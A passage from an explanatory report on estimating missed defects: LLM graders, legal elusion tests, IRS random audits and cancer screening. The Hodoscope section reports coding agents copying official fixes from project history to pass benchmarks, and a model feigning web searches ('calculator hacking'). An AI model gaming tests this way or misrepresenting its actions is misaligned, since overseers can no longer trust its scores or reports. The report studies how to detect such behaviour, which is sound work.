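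The grader's quality affects only the precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the estimate. When the model has graded every output, that variance depends almost entirely on how often the model and the people disagree. With the good grader, they disagree on about three outputs in 10,000, and people working without a model would have to read about 33,000 outputs to get an equally precise estimate. With the other grader, they disagree on ten in 10,000, which is also the rate at which people would find defects without a model. The typical error is then 310 with or without the model, so using it doesn't reduce the number of outputs the company's people have to read.

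False alarms can also cancel the benefit of using the model, and very few are needed when defects are rare. If the good grader wrongly marked 0.1% of sound outputs, the typical error would be about 340, slightly worse than without a model. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this makes the method at least as good as human labels alone in large samples. The same paper cites a finding that the original method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and its software does not report results with fewer than 15. If one output in a thousand is defective, 15 labeled outputs would almost certainly include no defects.

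The subsample that people check has to be random. If they check only the outputs that the model marked defective, they are reviewing by exception again. They would correct the good grader's 98 false alarms but find none of the 196 defects it passed.

Another common correction uses the grader's error rates, measured on a test set for which people have already settled the answers:

true rate = (model's rate − false-alarm rate) / (grader's recall − false-alarm rate)

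*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a bias-corrected estimate with valid confidence intervals and finds that it can be more precise than human evaluation alone if the grader is accurate enough. Dobi and colleagues list the formula above as an option, but Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and monitor the error rates.

For unflagged cases, the weak point is the test set, which may not represent the defects the filter missed. Suppose the grader with the blind spots catches 80% of the ordinary defects in the test set but only 10% of the defects the filter missed. With the 80% figure, the formula gives about 120 misses instead of 980, and a recall of 98% instead of 84%. Planted cases would cause the same error if they were easier to catch than the defects the filter misses. Prediction-powered inference avoids this error by measuring the grader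 on a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

No grader reduces the number of human verdicts needed to show that very rare harms are not being missed. If people read 3,000 unflagged outputs and agree with the grader on every one, up to 0.1% of outputs could still be defects that it passed. Showing that it passes at most one harmful output in ten million would take 30 million human verdicts without such a miss. A company that accepts fewer verdicts is assuming that its grader recognises the harm.

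### Finding new kinds of failure

Sampling and grading both count defects that someone has already defined. A reviewer may also miss the harm in an output because nobody has yet realised that agents behave that way. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests AI agents on repairing faults in real software. Some agents searched the project's saved history, found the official repair and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, it called the action "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue.

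The tool Hodoscope looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of agents. It splits each session into single actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out project-specific details. Hodoscope places the summaries on a map so that similar actions are close together, then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few actions from the highlighted areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

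The researchers used it to find a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The removed code was still in the project's history. After the test's maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points.

The researchers counted how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. On three sets of data, the counts were 1, 4 and 3 with Hodoscope, and 6, 91 and 29 with uniform random sampling. Random sampling therefore required reading 6 to 23 times as many actions. In at least two of the three sets, the misbehaviour made up 1% to 2% of the actions, so it was much more common than the misses in the running example. The researchers expect the tool to work less well on misbehaviour that occurs in only a few sessions, and to lose much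 of its advantage when all groups misbehave equally often.

Hodoscope doesn't estimate how often misbehaviour occurs, and its designers deliberately don't measure its precision or recall. If three of the first four actions a person reads are bad, that doesn't mean 75% of all actions are, because the tool put those four first for being distinctive. Weighting can't correct this, because the tool picks the highest-scoring action at each step, so actions have no known selection probabilities to weight by. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, since one would expect that result if the misbehaviour were absent, very rare or common to every group.

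Once a search finds a new kind of failure, the company can define it and count such failures in a random sample, including samples it has already read. Williams and colleagues first audit the simulated conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour, then write a grader for each new kind and measure how often it occurs. Looking back at GPT-5.1, they concluded that their audit would have caught "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a web search.

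Researchers used simulated conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A larger sample of simulated conversations would not have reduced those differences.

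## Reviewer error and full-population samples in legal document review

Lawsuits test review by exception closely, because one side has a strong interest in what the other side's review missed. In US civil cases, each party can ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute, and the other party must then search its own files, which may include millions of emails. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* that a lawyer who reads 300 documents a day would need nine years to read a million.

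Law firms therefore use software to rank the documents, a method called technology-assisted review. In continuous active learning, probably the most common version, lawyers judge whether the highest-ranked documents are relevant, and the software learns from their decisions and re-ranks the rest. The lawyers stop when new batches contain few relevant documents, and nobody reads the remaining ones. The documents the software gives to lawyers are the flagged cases here, and a relevant document is equivalent to a defect. Grossman and Cormack, who developed one of these tools, write that courts in the US, Ireland, the UK and Australia have approved the method, but that people still disagree about what makes a particular review good enough.

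### The elusion test

At the end of a review, lawyers usually run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the null set (the documents that the search set aside). The share of the sample they find relevant is the elusion rate (the unflagged defect rate).

A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how misleading the rate can be. *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023) describes what happened. Its author, Philip Favro, was the special master, an outside expert the court had appointed to settle such disputes. The filter was a set of keyword searches of five employees' email. Under an earlier order, Deal Genius repeated four of the searches and handed over 54 documents. It then read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones.

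That is an elusion rate of only 0.08%, but it implies that the null set contained about 490 relevant documents, nine times as many as the 54 that Deal Genius had just produced. On those figures, recall for that round of searching was about 10%. The 95% range for missed documents is about 60 to 1,780, so even the lower limit is more than 54.

The 10% recall figure is unfairly low for Deal Genius because it leaves out more than 2,000 documents that Deal Genius handed over after Favro found its earlier searches incomplete. If those count as found, recall was about 80%. The elusion rate is 0.08% either way, because the calculation excludes documents that a search found.

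Favro mentions that the two sides in a case may agree to stop searching once the share of relevant documents in the null set is below a benchmark, such as 2%. In a null set of this size, 2% would be about 11,800 relevant documents. If fewer than 2% of all the documents are relevant, even a search that found nothing would pass. Favro recognises the problem and suggests that, however low the rate, parties consider further searches when the null set is large and relevant documents are rare.

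O2COOL had asked for such a search, combining two people's names with words about neck fans. It returned 28 new documents, all relevant. O2COOL then proposed a broader search, which returned another 18, or 50 counting attachments and related messages. Deal Genius refused to read these, and Favro ordered it to. He reasoned that reading 50 documents was a modest burden. The null set had by then grown to more than 660,000 documents, and he thought reading them all to find an estimated 530 relevant ones would seem out of proportion to the case.

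Favro also doubted the elusion test itself, partly because none of the 28 documents had been in the sample. This reason is weak because a sample of 2,397 had only about an 11% chance of including any of them, and the test had already pointed to hundreds of missed documents. His better reason was that Deal Genius had exported two employees' entire mailboxes, so the null set may have included hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant years. Removing 300,000 irrelevant emails would have doubled the elusion rate without changing the number of missed documents. A party that reports only the rate can therefore lower it by collecting more irrelevant material.

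### When the reviewers are wrong

An elusion test can also go wrong because lawyers misjudge the documents they read. Favro's definition of the null set includes documents that lawyers read and rejected, but in technology-assisted review the term often covers only documents that nobody read. An elusion test limited to unread documents can't detect reviewers' mistakes on the documents the software showed them.

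Douglas Forrest, an executive at an e-discovery company who advises plaintiffs, argues against this assumption in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. He imagines a collection of 5,000,000 documents, of which reviewers have read 1,000,000. Forrest samples all three columns of this table, while an elusion test would sample only the last.

| | Accepted as relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
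| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test takes the 250,000 accepted documents at face value and adds the 80,000 that nobody read, so

recall = 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

Sampling all three groups gives

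recall = 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Nearly all the drop comes from the relevant documents that reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the irrelevant documents they accepted would lower recall to 74%. The example is also extreme, because 40% of the rejected documents in it are relevant. If only 4% were, recall would be 67%.

The three samples also allow the software and the reviewers to be judged separately. The software passed 525,000 of the 605,000 relevant documents to reviewers, a recall of 87%. The reviewers recognised only 43% of those as relevant. The elusion test's recall estimate of 76% is therefore too low for the software and far too high for the review as a whole. Clearer instructions to reviewers might help this law firm, while better software would make little difference.

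A company that reviews AI outputs can make the same check. In the running example, reviewers dismissed 15,000 flagged outputs as sound. Suppose 600 of those (4%) were defective, and the filter failed to flag another 980 defective outputs. The filter then flagged 5,600 of the 6,580 defective outputs, a recall of 85%, but the reviewers caught only 5,000, or 76%. Rereading a few hundred randomly chosen dismissed outputs would reveal the reviewers' errors, which a sample of unflagged outputs can't contain.

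### Elusion tests compared with blind samples

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in a real legal dispute in Ireland over the collapse of an insurance company, with about a billion US dollars at stake. They used 169,000 documents from three of the people involved. Ten barristers searched these for ten topics, using two competing tools for each topic, one from a leading commercial provider and one that Grossman and Cormack had developed. They stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200.

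An independent reader then judged a sample without knowing what the barristers had decided. The sample contained 400 documents from each of ten groups, defined by which tool had found them and how the barristers had classified them, and 1,600 that neither tool had found. The researchers also checked the provider's tool with the elusion test that the provider recommended. The barristers read the elusion sample first, and an independent reader read it later. The case settled before the researchers could finish every topic, but six topics have figures from all three checks.

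| Topic | Recall from the blind sample | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance reserves | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| Audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| Dealings with a related business | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| Loans and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

In five of the six topics, the original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample. For underwriting and pricing, it was 14 points lower. O'Halloran and colleagues concluded that lawyers should stop using the elusion test, and cited the original reviewers' bias as one reason. Bias can't be the whole explanation, because the independent reader's verdicts on the same documents raised the estimate for three of these topics and lowered it for only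 two. The estimate for loans and guarantees fell from 91% to 40%. In a sample of 1,500 documents, about 14 changed verdicts would be enough to cause that drop.

The clearest failure was on the company's period in administration, a topic that isn't in the table. The original reviewers' elusion test gave the provider's tool a recall of 89%. With about the same amount of reading, the rival tool found three times as many relevant documents, and its search wasn't finished. If the barristers' verdicts were roughly right, the provider's tool had found at most about a third of the relevant documents. Based on the independent reader's verdicts on the elusion sample, the provider's tool had a recall of 15%.

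Grossman and Cormack were among the researchers, and their own tool performed best in the comparison. The study's printed formula for recall is also puzzling, because it adds up the relevant documents in the samples but omits the size of the group each sample came from. Unweighted totals would give the wrong answer. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that the elusion test often gave much higher figures.

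The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap with a simpler design in a June 2026 working paper. Keeling, a co-managing partner of the firm, summarises the paper in *Results Are In*. Twenty-four reviewers spent 1,123 hours on about 45,000 documents from a public archive, using an active-learning tool made by the software company Relativity. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, which is harder to judge than whether it mentions opioids. Cimplifi, the company that ran the review, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers didn't know they were part of a study.

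The team's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, which gave a recall of 100%. A subject-matter expert then read a random 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing any earlier verdicts, and judged 73 relevant. The team had found only 64% of these. Redgrave, quoted by ACEDS, explains that both figures can be correct because the elusion sample came only from documents that the software had discarded, while reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents that the software had shown them. The software then learned from those rejections as if they were right.

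The zero may also be due to reviewer error, since reviewers who apply a legal standard too narrowly to the software's suggestions will probably apply it just as narrowly to an elusion sample.

Keeling gives the team's elusion rate as 3%, meaning that 3% of all the documents the review had treated as irrelevant, including those that reviewers had read, were relevant. Even with that rate, the review missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

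With only 73 relevant documents in the sample, the team's true recall could be from about half to three-quarters. The expert was also fallible. Redgrave showed him 151 documents that he had rejected but Relativity's newer generative AI tool had marked relevant, along with the tool's reasoning, and he changed his mind about ten. As Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, his blind reading had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, unless the tool's reasoning had misled him. Nobody tested whether its reasoning could also have led him to reject some of the 73. If all ten were relevant, the team's recall was between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten the team had found, so the expert's errors on those documents can't account for the gap.

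Relativity makes both tools and published Keeling's summary. A poor result for the older tool helps sell the newer one, which found 88% of the relevant documents. This conflict of interest is a good reason to be careful when comparing the tools, but it matters less when comparing the two checks on the same team's work.

### One blind sample from three piles

Forrest took his three sample sizes from Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), a case about the chicken industry. Grossman wrote the protocol as special master. Under it, once a party believes it has found nearly everything, it draws 500 documents from those its reviewers accepted, 500 from those they rejected and 2,000 from those that nobody read. It shuffles all 3,000 and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case.

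The party then weights each sample by the size of its pile, as in Forrest's example. The order accounts for reviewer error even if the reviewers worked without ranking software. For such a review, the sample has 500 accepted documents and 2,500 rejected ones.

The lawyer who reads the sample does not see which pile a document came from or how it was judged earlier. Someone who knows that a document comes from the discard pile expects it to be irrelevant, and may also know that finding relevant ones could prolong a review that everybody hopes is over. In Forrest's example, if such a reader missed half of the 40 relevant documents in the unread sample, the elusion test would give a recall of 86% instead of 76%. The order allows the reader to have taken part in the original review. O'Halloran and colleagues were stricter and used an independent reader, since a lawyer who took part may remember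 some of the documents.

Blinding doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which can also make a review look worse than it was. Suppose the 4,000,000 unread documents contained nothing relevant, but the reader wrongly marked one in 200 of the sampled ones as relevant. A sample of 2,000 would then produce ten false finds, leading to an estimate of 20,000 missed documents. A second lawyer should therefore check every sampled document marked as relevant.

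Gilbert's order describes a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but neither necessary nor sufficient. The two sides must also consider what the missed documents contain, since a thousand copies of a newsletter matter less than one email about fixing prices. If many important new documents remain in the rejected or unread piles, the party continues the review and repeats the check.

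Analyzing the piles separately helps to locate the fault. Many relevant documents in the rejected pile suggest that the reviewers need better instructions, while many in the unread pile suggest that the search stopped too early or that the software ranked documents badly. As special master in a later case, Grossman offered this protocol as one of two models for a check that would identify any problem with a party's documents and show where it was, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023).

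The sample covers only the documents that entered the review. The order assumes that the collection is already complete. Parties often use keywords to cut the collection down before they apply the ranking software. If keywords keep 50% of the relevant documents and the later review finds 70% of those, the whole process has a recall of 35%, as ACEDS points out. A full-population sample drawn after the keyword stage would give a recall of 70%.

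### Cost, proportionality and who has to prove a failure

Other courts have since adopted the protocol over the objections of the party that had to search. In April 2025 Rukhsanah Singh, a magistrate judge in New Jersey, ruled on a plan by Express Scripts, a defendant in a large case about insulin prices. The parties disagreed about how to train the software, when to stop and how to check the result, among other points, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). The plaintiffs objected to sampling only the null set. Express Scripts replied that its plan was proportionate and that it had the right to control its own method, according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*.

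Singh was reluctant to impose one side's method on the other, and agreed that the party with the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them. But on the limited evidence before her, she was concerned that the defendant's plan would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", so she ordered Express Scripts to follow the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. ACEDS reports that the court in a group of passenger lawsuits against Uber also rejected a check based only on an elusion sample. These rulings don't amount to a general rule, since Favro's 2023 order calls elusion testing standard practice and relies on no other kind of sample.

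*"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery* (Weiner and Backhouse, 2019) argues against making the protocol routine. Weiner and Backhouse, lawyers at a firm that represents employers, stress that the chicken case concerned a market with more than $30 billion in annual revenue, and that the parties had negotiated many of its procedures. US federal rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and don't require anyone to prove its quality with statistics or let an opponent decide when it is complete. The party that searches also pays for it. Weiner and Backhouse fear that arguments about method will cost more than they are worth, and cite a case in which a judge spent two full days hearing such an argument.

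The extra reading is a small part of this cost. A typical elusion sample already has up to 2,400 documents, so the protocol's 3,000 would add about two days' work at 300 documents a day, though an experienced lawyer's time is expensive. In a small case, 3,000 documents could be more than the review itself covered, but the protocol lets a party object that the samples are too large.

ACEDS points out in its article on sample sizes that the elusion test also has an advantage over a sample of the whole collection when relevant documents are rare. Redgrave's sample of 1,000 contained 73 relevant documents because about 7% of that collection was relevant. If only 0.7% had been relevant, the sample would have contained about seven, too few for a useful estimate of recall. Sampling each pile separately largely avoids this problem for the accepted documents, since a sample of 500 will include plenty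 of relevant ones even if relevant documents are a tiny part of the collection. The unread pile is as hard to measure as in an elusion test, and the protocol takes a slightly smaller sample from it.

Weiner and Backhouse mainly argue that a party shouldn't have to defend its search until its opponent has shown a specific failure. But most of the evidence of failure is in documents the opponent has never seen. O2COOL was able to show a failure because it could name two people whose emails were probably missing. An opponent in a case like Redgrave's would have had little evidence to cite, since the reviewers had misjudged documents on a difficult legal question and their own check had put recall at 100%. The objection is also mainly to scrutiny by the other side, so it gives a party no reason to avoid drawing the same blind sample for its own use before its lawyers certify that the search was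 reasonable.

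## Random audits in tax and medicine, and the objections to them

Tax agencies and medical laboratories use filters to choose which cases people review, and unlike the parties to a lawsuit, they do this year after year. Some also keep checking a share of the cases their filters passed, and their experience shows how much such checks reveal and what they cost.

### Scoring tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. Americans file about 160 million individual returns a year, so the agency accepts nearly all of them as filed.

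One of the IRS's main filters for individual returns is a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. It combines entries on a return into a score for how likely an audit is to change the tax significantly, and returns with high scores are more likely to be audited (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*).

To fit such a formula, the IRS needs returns whose true tax it knows. It fits the DIF to a random sample from its National Research Program, because using ordinary audits would create the same problem a bank has when it trains a fraud filter on its own alerts. The program sorts individual returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and tax credits, then draws returns at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only specific issues.

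The random audits have shown that a tax return may reveal little about the person who filed it. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), analysed the results for 2014 and 2015. About 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business had underreported it, by an average of $13,500. Of the 1.9 million taxpayers who reported a loss or no income at all, about 37% moved into a higher income group after the audit.

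The program replaced an older one, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, whose line-by-line audits had a reputation for being gruelling. The IRS planned a large new round for 1994 returns but abandoned it in 1995, after members of Congress objected to the burden on taxpayers and cut the agency's budget. Accounting Today describes the first study under the new program, which began in 2001, as the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988. For more than a decade, the IRS had no new random audits it could use to check whether its scoring formula still flagged the right returns.

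### From random audits to the tax gap

The IRS also uses the random audits to estimate the largest component of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. It put the gap at $696 billion for 2022, or about 15% of the tax due. Johnson points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that this projection still relies on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted to match 2022 filing patterns. If taxpayers have become more or less honest since then, the figure mostly won't reflect it. Bell (2026) reports in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that an update was due in autumn 2025 and that the IRS had still not released it in September 2026.

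Random selection doesn't correct for examiners' mistakes. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of the tax that individuals underreport, even in these thorough audits. The audits alone implied that individuals underreported $145 billion a year in tax for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS raised that estimate to $278 billion. It compared different examiners' results on similar returns, estimated what the best examiner would have found on all of them, and added the difference.

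This adjustment can't include anything that every examiner misses. It can also be too high if the examiners who find the most are sometimes wrong. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits independently looked for possible problems in the returns of people with incomes above $30 million. The two teams generally identified different issues. The IRS can't check an audit's findings by having someone redo it, as a law firm can by having a second lawyer reread a document, because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice.

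The sample has also shrunk, mainly because the IRS has had fewer staff and less money. GAO gives these approximate sizes.

| Tax year | Returns in the random-audit program |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

IRS officials expect the sample to stay at about 4,000. With the same design, cutting a sample from 14,200 to 4,000 nearly doubles its sampling error. A smaller sample also weakens the adjustment for missed tax, which generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income.

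### How often an audit finds nothing

The IRS judges its selection of returns largely by the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any adjustment. This rate is one minus precision, so it covers only the returns the IRS chose to audit.

In an experiment on past random audits of individual tax returns, Henderson and colleagues found that 53% of randomly chosen returns needed no change or a change of less than $200. Using a model to pick the returns with the largest predicted adjustments lowered that share, but only to 37%.

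The official rate can also make targeting look better than it is. The Washington Examiner's *Who should be afraid of audits?* quotes GAO explaining that the IRS closes an audit as a "change" if the taxpayer doesn't answer its letters. Some of these taxpayers may have filed correct returns, so GAO has asked the IRS to also calculate the rate without such audits.

A no-change rate is hard to interpret without a random sample, as IRS audits of large partnerships show. The IRS used an AI model to score more than 282,000 large partnership returns for 2021. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the model flagged 1,617, and staff looked closely at 150 and chose 78 for audit. Related transactions brought the total to 82. By the end of 2025, examiners had closed 36 of these audits, 33 of them (92%) with no change. The no-change rate for all partnership audits was 47% for 2021,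 according to *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS.

The 92% no-change rate is probably partly due to timing, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. Even if every unfinished audit led to a change, the final no-change rate would still be about 40%. The model may also have chosen badly, the partnerships may have complied with the law, or the examiners may have failed to untangle structures with many layers of owners. Auditing a random sample of large partnerships would help to separate these explanations. If 99% of random audits found nothing, audits selected by a model with a 92% no-change rate would be finding problems eight times as often. But the National Research Program samples individual returns, so it doesn't provide this baseline.

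### Adaptive Bin Sampling

The IRS runs its random and targeted audits separately. Henderson and colleagues tested whether their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, could use one set of audits both to raise revenue and to measure how much tax people underreport.

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency can audit a few returns with the highest predictions outright.
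3. A formula converts the other predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the scores favour risky returns. At one extreme, all returns have nearly the same score, and at the other, the riskiest few dominate.
4. The method groups returns with similar scores into bins. It draws a bin, with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until the audit budget runs out.
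5. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which Pinterest and Waymo also use, corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

Suppose an agency can audit 600 of 10,000 returns and has three bins, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Bin | Returns | Expected audits | Each audited return counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 8,000 | 60 | 133 |
| Medium risk | 1,400 | 180 | 7.8 |
| High risk | 600 | 360 | 1.7 |

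Most audits go to the riskiest returns, but every return has some chance of selection. The method is weak in the low-risk bin, where one unexpected $1,000 adjustment adds $133,000 to the estimate. The agency can therefore set a minimum chance of selection for each bin.

The researchers tested it on the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year, a method could "audit" 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 entries from each return. The results arrived after a year's delay, so all methods selected returns at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

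| Method | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | No-change rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
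| 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |

(The average error is how far the estimates were from the truth once averaged over the 20 subsets. The spread is the standard deviation between subsets.)

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits and only about 5% less than pure targeting, a difference within the margin of error. Its estimates were right on average, but any single estimate could be far from the true value.

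In a typical run, the model's estimates were closer to the truth: with the two kinds of error combined, they missed by about 19% with pure targeting and 10% with a tenth of audits chosen at random, compared with 25% to 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. The researchers still reject the model's estimates for official use because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. That is reasonable for an agency whose figures guide public policy. The researchers could measure the bias only because they had an audit result for every return, which a real agency never has. But choosing a tenth of audits at random roughly halved the model's typical error, which matters to an organisation that can tolerate some bias.

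The experiment also took the examiners' findings as the truth. Underreporting that examiners overlooked counted as honest reporting under every method.

### AI in the random sample itself

The IRS has moved towards combining the two aims. For the 2019 tax year, it drew half of its 8,000 research returns in the traditional way and half with AI models that predict noncompliance. From 2020, it used only the AI method.

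The new design has two parts. The first contains 1,500 returns, drawn at random from groups that the IRS forms partly by how likely the returns are to reveal new or unfamiliar kinds of noncompliance, and every return has a chance of selection. The second contains 2,500 returns that are more likely to have a large change in tax, and the IRS skipped it for 2020. Only the first part was designed to represent taxpayers as a whole, and it is about a tenth of the size of the 2015 sample. Fewer than 500 sampled returns a year now claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners, compared with more than 2,500 before. The IRS hopes to fill these gaps with data from ordinary audits, which will require assumptions about how it selected those audits.

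GAO criticised the IRS for adopting the new method before evaluating it and for leaving its documentation incomplete. GAO reported that by August 2025 the IRS had finished most of the documentation, but work on a process for validating the models was on hold and the evaluation plan was incomplete. The plan's measures include the number of no-change audits and the size of the adjustments. These are good measures of a targeted audit program, but a research sample could do badly on both and still give the more accurate estimate. The plan also compares the predicted number of no-change audits with the actual number, which is a better test of the models.

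The inspector general found a similar gap in the AI models for ordinary audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) reports that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models worked better than the methods they replaced. Staff cuts have made this harder to fix. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones.

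### Rereading negative smears

Cervical screening has used a similar check for decades. A laboratory specialist examines each Pap smear under a microscope and passes any that seem abnormal to a pathologist. The specialist is the filter, and a smear read as negative is an unflagged case.

A US federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires a laboratory to have a qualified person rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears its staff read as negative before it reports those results. The selection must include both random cases from the whole caseload and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Including high-risk patients helps to catch errors, but to estimate the error rate for all negative smears, the laboratory has to weight the two groups or use only the random cases.

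A random tenth of the negative smears will contain, on average, a tenth of the missed abnormalities. Suppose a laboratory reads 50,000 smears as negative in a year and is wrong about 250 of them. A random 5,000 would include about 25 errors. If the second reader recognises 80% of them, the laboratory corrects 20 results and 230 women still get a wrong one. The audit is therefore weak protection for patients, but it measures the laboratory's errors quite well. Finding 20 errors in 5,000 smears implies about 200 in total, with a range of roughly 120 to 310. The estimate of 200 is lower than the true 250 because the second reader also missed some errors.

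The same regulation also requires the laboratory to recheck any negative smears it has from the previous five years when a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer. This can show why the laboratory missed a particular case, but it can't give a miss rate because it starts from known failures.

In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration approved an automated system called AutoPap, first to choose which negative slides people should reread, and then to score slides before anyone had looked at them. In the second use, laboratories could report up to a quarter of slides as negative without a person seeing them. Choosing slides to reread by score should find more errors per slide than choosing at random, but the laboratory then learns little about the low-scoring slides. For the slides that nobody sees, a laboratory has to rely on the trials that preceded approval, unless people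 read a random sample of them.

### Cancers found between mammograms

Breast screening programmes can also detect misses through interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grew after the mammogram, but others were already there.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk images, and one still read each low-risk image. An earlier analysis of the trial found that this reduced the number of readings by 44%.

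| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported programme did at least as well as the old one with much less reading.

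Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 11 more interval cancers, for a total of 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

The two groups were nearly the same size, and random assignment should have given them similar numbers of cancers, yet 420 were found in one and only 355 in the other. Chance may explain some of this gap, but the ordinary group probably also had dozens of cancers that neither screening nor symptoms had revealed by the end of the follow-up. If it really had 420 cancers, the sensitivity of its screening was 62%, not 74%. Counting only the misses that are later discovered makes recall look too high, as it does with fraud disputes. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding them isn't always a benefit.

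The trial doesn't support leaving low-risk images unread. Radiologists read every image in both groups, and any cancer they noticed in a low-risk image counted as a success for AI-supported screening. A programme in which software alone cleared those images would have to be tested separately.

### Low yield

The simplest objection to reviewing unflagged cases is that most of them are fine. This objection is stronger when errors are rarer. In the tax experiment, nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 in unreported tax, a higher rate than in many targeted reviews. In the smear example, only one reread slide in 200 contains an error.

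A random sample meant for measurement is useful even if it finds few problems, because a sample with no misses still limits how many there can be. Low yield is a valid objection when random review is meant to catch defects, as the smear example shows, or when a harm is too rare for a sample of any practical size to measure.

### Burden on the innocent

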